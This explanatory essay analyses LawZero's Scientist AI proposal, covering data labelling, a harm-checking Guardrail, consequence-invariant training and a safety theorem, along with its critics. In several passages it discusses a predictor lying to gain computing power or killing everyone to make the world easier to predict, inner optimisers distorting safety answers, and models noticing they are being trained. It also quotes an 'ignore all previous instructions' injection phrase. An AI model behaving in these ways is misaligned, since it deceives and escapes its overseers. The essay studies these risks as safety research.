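People write for their own reasons, so a text can be poor evidence for what it asserts. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, gave the example of a job candidate who tells the interviewer "I agree with you". The candidate may agree, or may only want the job. In both cases it is true that the candidate said it, and a system can learn from that fact without assuming that the candidate agrees.

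The designers call this kind of record a communication act. It contains the words, their source, where they appeared and the date. A factual record states something about the world as true, and the designers use it only for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. They record everything else as a communication act, including strings that assert nothing, such as "Hello!".

In a hospital's files, a thermometer's log of 39.1 degrees at eight o'clock is a factual record, while a nurse's note that the patient feels better is a communication act. A textbook's statement that aspirin lowers fevers is also a communication act, no matter how many doctors accept it.

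Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on the result would tend to repeat it. With labelled records, each repetition is evidence about the people who say such things, and need not change the Predictor's estimate of the Earth's shape. Labelling might also weaken a common attack on language models, in which someone inserts an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" into the input. The Predictor would treat the instruction as something that somebody wrote. LawZero expects such attacks to become less effective but says the matter needs more study.

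Bengio compared ordinary training to training an actor, who learns to imitate or please people. He wants to train something closer to a psychologist, who hears the same words and tries to work out why people said them.

### From "A wrote X" to "X is true"

Someone may have written X because X is true. The design therefore requires the system to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a record shows that somebody asserted X. The truth of X is a hidden variable, meaning that no record contains its value and the Predictor has to infer it.

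Suppose X is "the bridge needs repair" and A is an engineer. Before anyone has written anything, the probability of X is 0.3. If the bridge needs repair, the engineer writes a warning with probability 0.6. If it doesn't, the engineer writes one anyway with probability 0.2, out of caution or by mistake. Once the warning has appeared, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | A wrote X) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

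The warning raises the probability only from 0.3 to 0.56 because this engineer raises a fair number of false alarms. If a second engineer with the same record inspects the bridge independently and also writes a warning, the probability rises to 0.79. If the second engineer just copied the first warning, the probability stays at 0.56.

A model that learns only how often people write X needs just the denominator of this calculation, 0.32, which is the probability that the engineer writes a warning. It can get that number exactly right without separating the 0.18 that comes from bad bridges from the 0.14 that comes from sound ones. If a thousand websites reprint the warning, such a model will be more likely to produce it, because the sentence has become more common. The Predictor should instead count the thousand copies as roughly one piece of evidence.

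A large language model may well compute internally whether the bridge is sound, since that would help it predict what an inspector will write next. But it is trained to predict the inspector's words, so a user who asks about the bridge may get what a mistaken person would write.

The Predictor would learn the 0.3, the 0.6 and the 0.2 through training, which adjusts the network so that its hidden variables make the actual records more probable. For example, if engineers' warnings tend to precede emergency closures, a network that connects both to the state of the bridge will predict the records better than one that treats them separately. The Predictor can therefore learn about facts that no record states.

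### Quick answers and reasoned ones

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through the network, which the designers compare to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. It can also answer more slowly with help from the Explainer, a second trained component, which proposes statements that bear on the question. The Predictor judges how probable those statements are and how probable the answer would be if they were true or false, and then averages:

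P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Here x is the condition, y is the statement in question, and the sum runs over the possible truth values z of the proposed statements. There are usually too many combinations to add up, so the system averages over a sample of them.

The designers illustrate this with a proof sketch. Suppose a mathematician asks about a conjecture and the Predictor quickly gives it a probability of 0.5. The Explainer then proposes two lemmas from which the conjecture would follow. The Predictor gives the first lemma a probability of 0.9, and the second 0.8 if the first holds, so both hold with probability 0.72. If both hold, the conjecture is nearly certain, at 0.99. If either fails, this proof fails but the conjecture may still be true, say with probability 0.4. The weighted average is 0.72 × 0.99 + 0.28 × 0.4, or about 0.82.

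The Explainer can suggest anything, but the Predictor judges how likely each suggestion is to be true. If the Explainer proposes a false lemma, the Predictor should give it a low probability, and the sketch will then lend little support to the conjecture. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement with proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

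If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the Explainer would not change the answer. The formula is an identity of probability theory, so the Predictor would give 0.82 immediately and get the same result whichever lemmas the Explainer proposed. The slow answer can be better only because the quick one was inconsistent with what the network had already learned. It could also be worse, because a poor Explainer might mislead an imperfect Predictor through its choice of lemmas, much as a barrister can mislead a jury by choosing which honest witnesses to call. Training is supposed to reduce this danger by penalising inconsistencies such as the one between 0.5 and 0.82.

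The mathematician receives the sketch along with the number, much as the landlord received a trace from the cognitive emulation. Anyone who doubts the second lemma can ask about it and get another sketch. But the questioning has to stop somewhere, and at that point a neural network gives a probability without reasons.

### Answering, withholding and checking

The Predictor interacts with the outside world only through a Scaffold, which is made of ordinary code. The Scaffold sends it questions and can release an answer, withhold it, or first check it with the Guardrail, which is the same Predictor given a question about harm. If the Scaffold withholds the answer, the user gets the symbol "noprediction".

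For each answer, the Guardrail estimates the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have described in advance, if the Scaffold releases the answer and if it stays silent. It compares the two in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The rule is to withhold the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if silent ≥ α

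where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If an answer would lower the risk, the rule counts the increase as zero.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.02 if it answers. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −3.9, so answering raises them by about 3.0, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 20. A threshold of 1 allows an answer to multiply the odds by at most about 2.7, so the Scaffold withholds this one.

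In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the statement a 55 per cent chance of being true, and the Guardrail puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30 per cent. LawZero calls that risk clearly too high and has the Scaffold withhold the answer. But the rule also depends on the chance of harm without an answer, which the example leaves out. With a threshold of 1, if that chance is 1 per cent, answering adds 3.7 to the log-odds of harm and the Scaffold blocks the answer. If the chance is already 25 per cent because the user is very likely to go ahead regardless, answering adds only 0.25 and the Scaffold releases the answer.

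The 2025 plan set a limit on the probability of harm itself, which would catch both cases if the limit were, say, 1 per cent. It would also block every answer about a situation that was already dangerous, including answers that made it safer. The newer rule counts only what the answer adds to the risk, but it measures this in log-odds, which can make a large increase look small. An answer that raises the probability of a war from 40 to 60 per cent adds about 0.8 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 1 would allow it. A cautious operator could apply both rules.

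The designers point out that the comparison assumes silence is a safe default. This assumption is reasonable for a website that answers questions, but it may not be for a system that controls a power station's cooling, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. They say such cases need a separate analysis.

A series of answers can also do harm even if each one passes the Guardrail. If ten answers each add 0.9 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulate, the odds rise about 8,000-fold, which would raise a risk of one in 100,000 to about 7.5 per cent. The Guardrail can account for earlier questions, but it compares releasing each answer only with withholding that one answer. The designers therefore set a separate limit for the whole sequence as part of their formal safety argument.

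For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues would also limit users to questions in the factual form and bar questions about what some agent would do. Otherwise, a user could ask "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" and get instructions from a system that only makes predictions.

The same check could apply to an action that another AI proposes. Bengio and colleagues would require the Guardrail to be at least as capable as that AI, so that the AI can't easily outwit it. The check is only as good as the Predictor's estimates of harm, whichever way the Scaffold uses the Guardrail.

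### The case for accuracy

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the Predictor honest in a narrow sense, meaning that its answers depend on the data, the prior and the available computing power, and not on any preference about the effects of those answers. Training is meant to ensure this by never favouring a version of the network because of the effects of its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. Given only the evidence available in 1850, it would justifiably assign Newton's theory of gravity a very high probability.

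The accuracy argument starts with a requirement that the training penalty be zero when every answer equals the posterior and positive otherwise. Log loss does something similar for the tumour classifier, where somebody eventually finds out whether the patient had a tumour. But the records may never show whether the bridge needed repair. For hidden facts like this, the penalty has to come from inconsistencies among the Predictor's own probabilities and from how well the hidden facts explain the records. The designers specify the properties the penalty must have but don't commit to a formula.

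With such a penalty and enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior. The designers prove that highly confident mistakes become vanishingly rare as training continues. They define such a mistake with an adjustable margin ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor makes one when it gives a probability above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.1.

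The proof takes only a few lines because it relies heavily on an assumption. In every such failure, the Predictor is off by more than 0.05. The designers assume that, on the questions people will ask it, the share of answers with an error that large shrinks towards zero, so the share of failures must shrink too. This is valid, but it gives no new reason to believe that training will get close to the posterior. The result also concerns typical questions, so the Predictor could still make confident mistakes on unusual ones.

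Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more computing power reliably improves accuracy. The 2026 version is more cautious, saying that the error rate may rise at times on its way down and guaranteeing convergence only in the limit. It also assumes that a correct theory is among those the system can express, that the records contain enough information to identify it, and that nobody has chosen the records to mislead.

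### Where verified facts are scarce

Physics and medicine have plenty of measurements, but nearly every record in history or politics is a communication act. The Predictor would therefore have to answer factual questions in fields where its training data contained few factual statements, and "X is true" might not mean what the user takes it to mean in those fields.

The bridge example shows how the meaning could change. Suppose the Predictor has seen many engineers' warnings but never an inspection result. It could explain the warnings by supposing that 30 per cent of bridges need repair, and that engineers warn about 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. It could equally suppose that 70 per cent need repair, and that engineers warn about 20 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others. Both versions predict warnings for 32 per cent of bridges, so the Predictor can't tell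 from the warnings alone which is right. In the first version, a warning raises the probability of a fault from 0.3 to 0.56. In the second, it lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.44, because engineers are more likely to warn about sound bridges than faulty ones.

A more likely mistake is that the Predictor confuses truth with general agreement. For much of the twentieth century, doctors wrote that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and "most doctors believe X" explains their articles at least as well as "X is true". If the Predictor had taken the factual form to mean "most doctors believe X", it would have confidently reported the consensus as fact. Biopsies and trials of antibiotics eventually showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, but no comparable test can settle a question such as why a government fell.

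The designers reply that the words in a statement also occur elsewhere. "Needs repair" appears in inspection records, contracts, translations and sentences that contradict one another, and the Predictor has to make sense of all of them together. A private meaning would have to fit all these uses, and the prior would penalize the extra description it needs. The designers also expect facts to make better explanations than opinions, because one fact can account for many reports. A compound's toxicity, for example, can explain a journal article, a factory's safety notice and a lawsuit, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

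I find no proof of this in the mathematics of the design, and the designers don't offer one.

They present both points as premises for experiments to confirm, and suggest some tests. Researchers could give the Predictor the same claim in factual form and as a communication act, and see whether the answers differ where they should. They could reword or translate a statement and check that its probability stays the same. They could also ask factual questions in a field where the Predictor's training data consists mostly of what people have said, and compare the answers with held-out measurements.

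If the evidence doesn't fix the meaning of a statement, the designers want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer or the Scaffold to withhold it. That would be the right behaviour, but a Predictor that treats consensus as truth won't necessarily be uncertain when it should be. For example, it would treat the records on ulcers as very clear. The designers promise less on moral questions, and say that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

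### Too many possibilities to add up

Even with the right meanings, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, estimating how probable wet grass is after rain is fairly easy, but working out how probable rain is when the grass is wet means considering every other cause, such as snow, sleet or a neighbour's sprinkler, in every combination. Fifty yes-or-no unknowns have about a quadrillion combinations, and a question about the economy involves far more than fifty unknowns.

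A neural network can learn to estimate the result without doing the sum. Most of the calculation then happens once, during training, and answering each later question takes little compute. The Explainer helps by picking out the few unknowns that matter most. Only experiments can show how close these estimates come to the posterior on hard questions.

Limited computing power also affects which theories the system relies on. Quantum physics should in principle predict the behaviour of a large molecule, but the calculation is too long to finish. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect their system to favour the rougher theories of chemistry for such molecules, as human scientists do. How much weight the system gives a theory in practice then depends on how easy the theory is to use as well as how well the evidence supports it.

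The designers recommend safety margins for high-stakes decisions. If engineers know that the Predictor is usually within two percentage points of the posterior, they can treat an estimated risk of 3 per cent as if it were 5. But the designers leave measuring that error to future work, so nobody yet knows how wide the margin should be.

### The missing labeller

The design depends on sorting the records correctly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists what the sorting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. A typical training set is far too large for people to sort by hand, so a program would have to do it.

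Many records are hard to classify as either factual statements or communication acts. A table of blood pressures in a medical journal could be read as a set of direct measurements or as a claim by the article's authors, and authors occasionally invent their data. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, although no instrument measures that directly, while the formal paper treats communicated scientific theories as communication acts.

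Labelling a false statement as fact does much more harm than labelling a true measurement as a communication act. The Predictor treats a factual record as certain, so no amount of contrary evidence can correct a false one, whereas it can still infer that a mislabelled measurement is true. This is a good reason for the designers' cautious default. But a very cautious labeller would leave few factual records, and the Predictor needs those to learn what the factual form means. The designers expect labelling errors to be rare and propose checks on data quality, but a working labeller would have to be strict enough to keep out falsehoods and still let in enough facts.

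### Tests of the parts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments, so it gives no error rate for labelling, no comparison of quick and reasoned answers, and no count of harmful answers that a Guardrail caught or missed. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the paper's release in July 2026, described the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and said the team was proposing experiments to test them.

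LawZero's *Research* page of selected papers includes one experiment, on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off part of the activity (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as which sentence they had disturbed. They tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All of them located the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. The largest Qwen model did better than chance even without examples, and improved as the disturbance grew stronger.

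Engineers have used dropout during training, so the result raises the possibility that a model could notice when it is being trained. That is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment didn't involve labelled records, a Predictor, an Explainer or a Guardrail.

Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. The designers intend to train the final Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't pick up the habits of existing language models. But they suggest that researchers could first train an existing model further on labelled records and see whether it becomes more accurate and safer than the original, a test that could take fairly few resources.

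## The formal argument that such a predictor would be safe

Nobody has yet trained a complete Scientist AI, so the case for its safety is still a mathematical argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* starts from two points at which the Predictor should be harmless. Before training, it is a random network that produces noise. If training could finish, it would return the exact posterior, which has no preference about the effects of its answers. Real training stops between these points, when the network is capable but still makes mistakes. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that those mistakes form a dangerous pattern.

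In an April 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" he asked. Such a network can do little harm, but mainly because it is useless, so the theorem has to show that a network can become accurate and keep the protection.

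### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no version of the model gains an advantage because of what its deployed answers bring about. The rule applies to the training penalty, to the way training adjusts the network, and to the developers' choice among saved versions. It forbids:

- reinforcement learning that rewards what happens in the world after an answer, even if the reward is for preventing harm
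- choosing among saved versions by the errors they make after deployment
- favouring a version because of consequences that somebody merely predicts or hopes for
- feeding the results of deployment back into the same training run

The ban on using errors after deployment keeps developers from selecting a version for its power to make predictions come true. Suppose two saved versions fit the old records equally well. One forecasts that a bank will survive. The other forecasts that it will fail, and the bank does fail because depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money. The second version now has the better record, and developers naturally want to keep the version that predicts best. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system trained to be right in future might go further, lying to get more computing power or killing everyone because an empty world is easier to predict.

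A company that retrained its model several times and kept the version with the fewest customer complaints would also break the rule, even if its training code contained nothing about customers.

The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, and the Guardrail depends on its doing so. Developers can also add what happened after deployment to the records for a later version. To keep prediction and selection apart, the designers suggest splitting the training penalty in two. One part trains the network to explain past records. The other makes its predictions about the future follow from those explanations, while a block in the code stops errors in the predictions from altering the explanations. This prevents training from making the network treat a dam as sound just because doing so improves its forecasts.

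Some questions have more than one correct answer because publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose depositors would stay calm if the system published a 5 per cent chance that their bank will fail, but would panic if it published 90 per cent. Either figure would be correct once published. The Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each figure, and the Scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the figure with the lower risk of harm. This still involves choosing an outcome, but the choice is made in code that people can inspect.

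The designers also give a formal definition based on symmetry. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing a forecast of the next step makes that step more likely. A Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number towards +5, and its mirror image would steer it towards −5. Left and right are equally likely beforehand, so consequence-invariant training must treat these two Predictors alike. A Predictor that was itself symmetric couldn't steer the number to +5, because it would have to favour a step to the right when the number was at zero, and symmetry rules out favouring either direction there.

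The predictor could still push the number towards zero, because the mirror leaves zero unchanged. The designers acknowledge this, and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyse. They argue that there are many, because random future events can be swapped without changing their overall probability. But it is hard to say what the mirror image of "the company buys more computers" would be. The designers also leave the exact relation between the formal definition and the plain rule to future work.

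### What counts as a dangerous predictor

The theorem concerns a harmful event, H, such as people losing much of their ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. The designers compare the chance of H when the guarded system runs with the chance when it never answers anything. A Predictor is dangerous if running it adds more than a chosen amount, A_safe, to the log-odds of H over the whole deployment. If A_safe is 1, an acceptable Predictor can raise a risk of one in a million to at most about 2.7 in a million.

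These chances come from the exact posterior, which may differ from the truth. If the records contain no hint that a new solvent is toxic, the posterior assigns a low probability to harm from recommending it. A Predictor that recommends the solvent to every factory in the world then doesn't count as dangerous, even if the solvent poisons many people.

Even the exact posterior might not meet the standard, because answers that each pass the Guardrail can add up to a large risk. The designers therefore assume that the posterior, used with the Guardrail, stays within A_safe for the whole deployment. They say developers must check or assume this for each harm and each use. If the assumption holds, and training brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. They offer this simpler result as a fallback for readers who reject their main theorem. It is less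 useful in practice because any Predictor will be deployed before its training reaches that limit.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The main theorem relies on three premises. The first is that serious harm requires many wrong safety judgements that fit together. The designers give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks. To do severe harm to a hundred healthy users, the chatbot might need the Guardrail to approve a hundred bad replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, about one in 10^20,000 would make all of them. The designers call this a heuristic and say that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

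In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made the same point with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a game takes a hundred moves, a random player wins with probability 10^−200. Bengio proposed measuring agency by how unlikely a system would be to achieve its goals by chance.

The designers restrict the argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. This restriction is fair for a theorem about hidden goals, but it excludes some of the accidents people fear most. For example, one wrong approval could be enough to release a working recipe for a very contagious virus.

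The designers also need dangerous Predictors to be rare at every level of training loss, the penalty that measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. They sort randomly initialised Predictors into narrow bands with similar losses, and define R_shell as the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. Overall rarity would not be enough, because dangerous networks could make up one in a trillion random networks but half of the accurate ones, and training selects for accuracy. The training penalty must also give substantial weight to questions about harm, or a Predictor could get all of them wrong and still have a low loss.

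The remaining premise is that training doesn't favour the dangerous Predictors within a band. Their rarity doesn't establish this, because accurate networks are also extremely rare among random ones and training still finds them. AlphaGo found rare winning strategies because its training rewarded wins. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward bringing about H or any other outcome, so the designers expect it to produce a dangerous Predictor only by accident. They define C_bad as an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of a band.

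### The bound and an illustration

The theorem combines the two quantities. At any step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof takes a few lines. Training has some probability of being in each loss band, and a certain share of the Predictors it would produce there is dangerous. The overall probability of danger is the average of these shares, weighted by the probability of each band. No share is larger than C_bad × R_shell, so the average can't be larger either. The designers call the theorem algebraic once the limit on enrichment is assumed. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and nobody can currently calculate either.

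An example with invented numbers shows what the bound depends on. Suppose H requires twelve wrong approvals, and in every band one in ten random Predictors makes any given one of them. If the errors are independent, the dangerous share is 0.1^12, or 10^−12. If training can make this share a thousand times larger, the bound is 10^−9, or one in a billion, which most people would accept.

If a single fault, present in one Predictor in a hundred, causes all twelve errors, then R_shell is at least 0.01. With the same thousandfold enrichment, the bound is at least 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Requiring twelve thousand errors instead of twelve wouldn't help, because the same fault would cause them all. Similarly, the chatbot's 10^−20,000 would become 0.01 if one Predictor in a hundred treated flattery as harmless wherever it appeared.

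The same network makes every safety judgement, so a single fault could affect all of them. If the Predictor had not yet learned that releasing an answer can change the risk of harm, it would give the same estimate for answering and for staying silent, and the Guardrail would approve every answer, including instructions for making a nerve agent. This could happen without any hidden plan. The designers point out that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which should make a long deception harder, but this would not stop it from repeating the same mistake.

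Training probably penalises such a crude fault, and developers probably wouldn't deploy a Predictor that still had it. But training might penalise subtler faults only slightly, and they might survive testing. Crude faults also matter, because the theorem is supposed to hold at every step of training, including the steps at which they are common.

### The geometric defence

In an appendix, the designers explain why they expect dangerous Predictors to be rare even among those with the same loss. They treat each of the d possible questions as a separate direction in which a Predictor can be wrong, so its errors form a vector in d-dimensional space. Harm depends only on its answers to m of these questions. If the vector's direction is random, those m questions account on average for a fraction m/d of the total squared error. A Predictor is dangerous only if they account for much more, which almost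 never happens by chance when d is very large.

Suppose there are a million questions and a hundred of them matter for H. Those hundred would typically account for 0.01 per cent of the squared error. If danger requires 1 per cent, the designers' formula puts the dangerous share below e^−18,100, which is less than 10^−7,860.

Their full bound makes allowances for real networks. In simplified notation, the dangerous share of a loss band after some amount of training is at most

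exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

Here dΨ is the rarity that comes from geometry, 18,100 in the example. N is the number of different error patterns enough to cause H. K₀ measures how far random initialisation departs from an even spread of errors. K measures how well the features that affect training, such as the slope of the loss, happen to single out dangerous Predictors. The designers expect log N and K to grow with m, the number of harmful questions, not with the far larger d. In the example, log N and K might be in the hundreds, which would barely reduce 18,100.

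But a network's errors on different questions aren't independent, because it answers all of them with the same internal numbers. Adjusting it on one question changes its answers to many others. The designers recognise that harmful errors can stop being geometrically rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can change a great deal without much change in its loss. If the hundred harmful questions typically accounted for 1 per cent of the error instead of 0.01 per cent, the formula would no longer imply that danger is unlikely.

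The designers suggest that K₀ could even help if every prediction starts near 50 per cent, because a dangerous Predictor would have to put the probability of harm well below that. This would be true of a Guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm, like the one in the 2025 plan, but not of the newer rule, which compares two estimates. If both are 50 per cent, the difference is zero and the Guardrail releases the answer.

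Researchers could test parts of this. They could choose a harmless pattern of errors as a stand-in for danger, take many networks with similar losses, and see whether the slope of the loss predicts which ones have the pattern. If it does, K may be large. They could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none might have missed them. In April, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that measures such as adding random noise during training would help secure the guarantee. The claim in the July paper is more cautious, that the effect of noise on C_bad still needs study.

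### What the designers prove and what they assume

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has the symmetry that defines consequence-invariance | Proved from the definitions |
| The posterior, used with the Guardrail, stays within A_safe | Assumed; developers must check it for each use |
| Serious harm requires many coordinated errors | A restriction on which harms the theorem covers |
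| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Supported by a geometric argument, but not established for any particular harm |
| Training enriches the dangerous share by at most C_bad | Assumed |
| C_bad is small because training ignores consequences | Argued informally |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given the limit on enrichment |
| The more detailed bound with K, K₀, N and dΨ | Proved from further assumptions about geometry and training |

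When LawZero released the paper, it made the bolder claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The limit result supports this, since a Predictor that reaches the posterior is both accurate and, if the Guardrail is adequate, safe. The main theorem doesn't show that each gain in accuracy makes the Predictor safer, because it gives the same bound for every step of training. The true risk could easily rise before it falls, since the network starts out random and can do almost nothing.

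### Risks outside the theorem

The theorem covers harm from hidden goals in a single Predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as underestimating a drug's risks because the trials were small. It also doesn't cover misuse by people who use accurate answers to do terrible things, or hostile questions written to find the Predictor's weak spots. Agents that use the Predictor as a component need a separate safety case, as do groups of interacting Predictors, which might be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. *AI Safety* therefore treats the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, with independent verification and operational controls around it.

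Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that the guarantee also doesn't cover the cheaper test, which is to train an existing language model further on labelled records. The theorem compares the trained Predictor with a random starting point, and a model that has already learned to imitate people is a very different starting point. The theorem may therefore not cover some of the first systems tested.

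Outside critics have mostly addressed earlier versions of the argument. In 2025, Bengio and other researchers published a guarantee for a guardrail that judges each action by the highest estimate of harm among a set of well-supported theories. With high probability, the true risk is no greater than that estimate. The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system can consider and the system gave it some probability at the outset. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on that work, accepts the mathematics but calls this condition circular. Confirming it would require checking that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, a check the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

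The 2026 theorem avoids this problem in its proof because it measures danger by the posterior. The problem still applies to whether the system is safe in the real world. The designers argue that their theories can be computer programs of any length, so every known scientific theory could be among them. That is a good reason to think the list includes a correct theory, but it doesn't show that a finite set of records would give that theory enough weight to reveal a particular danger.

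Another objection, from a comment on an online summary of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, is that several models of the world might fit all the data but give different, internally consistent answers. A superintelligent system could choose among them, perhaps without people noticing. The designers answer that the correct prediction averages over all the models, so there is only one right answer for a given prior and set of records. A perfect Predictor would therefore have no such choice, but an imperfect one would keep some freedom, and how much depends on which errors remain after training.

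The same commenter thought that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, because a program that grades chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone plays the moves it grades highest. Another participant replied that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more its signal depends on outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the more tightly it connects the system to the world. A system trained for years on a company's share price would be near the top of this scale, today's language models some way down, and a pure predictor at the bottom. This claim is much weaker than the theorem's but easier to believe, because it doesn't depend on the size of C_bad or R_shell.

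### What a network represents and what it reports

A Predictor might also give answers that don't match what it has inferred internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in 2021. Suppose a contractor fakes the readings from a bridge's sensors and the inspectors record the bridge as sound. A network may infer from other evidence that the readings are fake. If its training treats the inspectors' records as correct, it will score better by reporting what an inspector would conclude than by reporting the state of the bridge. Both ways of answering give the same results whenever the inspectors are right, so ordinary tests won't distinguish them.

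The Scientist AI's labelled records and its Explainer are both meant to help. If the network's answer depends on the assumption that the readings are fake, the Explainer's statements should include that assumption. If the network produces a respectable explanation that doesn't support its answer, training should penalise the inconsistency.

The designers accept that this solves only part of the problem. A network may have internal representations that never appear in words. An inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process that training has produced by accident, could in principle produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The designers reply that it would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, and that the theorem makes this unlikely. This reply is only as strong as the case that coordinated errors are rare, and a single inner optimiser could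 cause many errors at once.

Bengio made a more limited promise in the 2025 talk. The Predictor can sort statements into true, false and unknown. It might call a statement unknown even when it could work out the answer, but with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be right. A question about future harm seldom has a certain answer, so Bengio would ask instead whether the posterior probability of harm lies in some range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer. If the Predictor can't settle it, the system should block the action.

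This asymmetry suits a guardrail, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. But like the accuracy argument, the promise holds only in the limit, and only if the statements mean what people take them to mean. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that those meanings would drift, and he suggested comparing them with how a normal language model uses the same words. This check would catch a Predictor that used "sound" to mean "painted green", but it might well miss one that used it to mean "an inspector would call it sound", because normal language models learned the word from what people write.

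Researchers have also tried to read a model's internal states directly, for example with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In an August 2026 study, Damiano Fornasiere and four co-authors found that these oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model to build them from, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026). An auditor with only the suspect model would not have a safe base model. The study tested a worst case, in which the model's odd behaviour was fully developed, and left open whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model could audit a later one. A team that trained a Predictor from scratch could try this because it would have those early versions.

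## The case that hard thinking needs motivation

Proving that a predictor has no desires is of little use if hard thinking requires them. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and then turned to neuroscience, believes it doesn't. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposed building intelligent machines by copying the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain, and leaving out the older parts beneath it, which produce the drives.

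On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Jeff Hawkins defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He described the human neocortex as some 150,000 columns that all build models and then vote on what is being perceived. The circuitry looks much the same in the regions for sight, touch and language, so Hawkins thinks they all use a single learning method. The neocortex also grew very quickly in our ancestors, over a few million years, which is a short time to evolve many new mechanisms but long enough to make more copies of an old one.

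In the book, Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, and "a map has no motivations on its own". He imagines the old brain announcing that it is hungry. The neocortex calmly reports two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the word "tiger" and rules out the field. Engineers could replace the old brain with goals they choose. Hawkins thinks they would have to supply some, because otherwise a team of construction robots on Mars would sit idle all day. Conjecture relies on much the same picture when it expects that desires can be factored out of human thinking.

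Neuroscientists dispute the anatomy. Birds and crocodiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and the human neocortex constantly exchanges signals with "old" structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that help select actions. Hawkins's account of learning creates another difficulty. He told Fridman that people learn a house by walking through it and opening doors, and an app by pressing things to see what happens. Even if the resulting map has no destination, the learner has to decide where to go and look while making it.

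### Reward for thoughts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepts more of Hawkins's picture than most critics do. Like Hawkins, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, but he puts much of the basal ganglia on the learning side. He thinks the neocortex stores the meaning of "get out of debt", while the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, stores the wish to do it. So he agrees that the same learning machinery could serve very different goals, but he doubts that it would be much use without any.

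Byrnes argued in 2021 that the neocortex contains many small models that compete for influence, which they gain by predicting correctly and by leading to reward. In a machine without reward, the models would compete only on the accuracy of their predictions. Accuracy can't be used to choose between predictions that make themselves true, such as "I will move my arm" when thinking it moves the arm.

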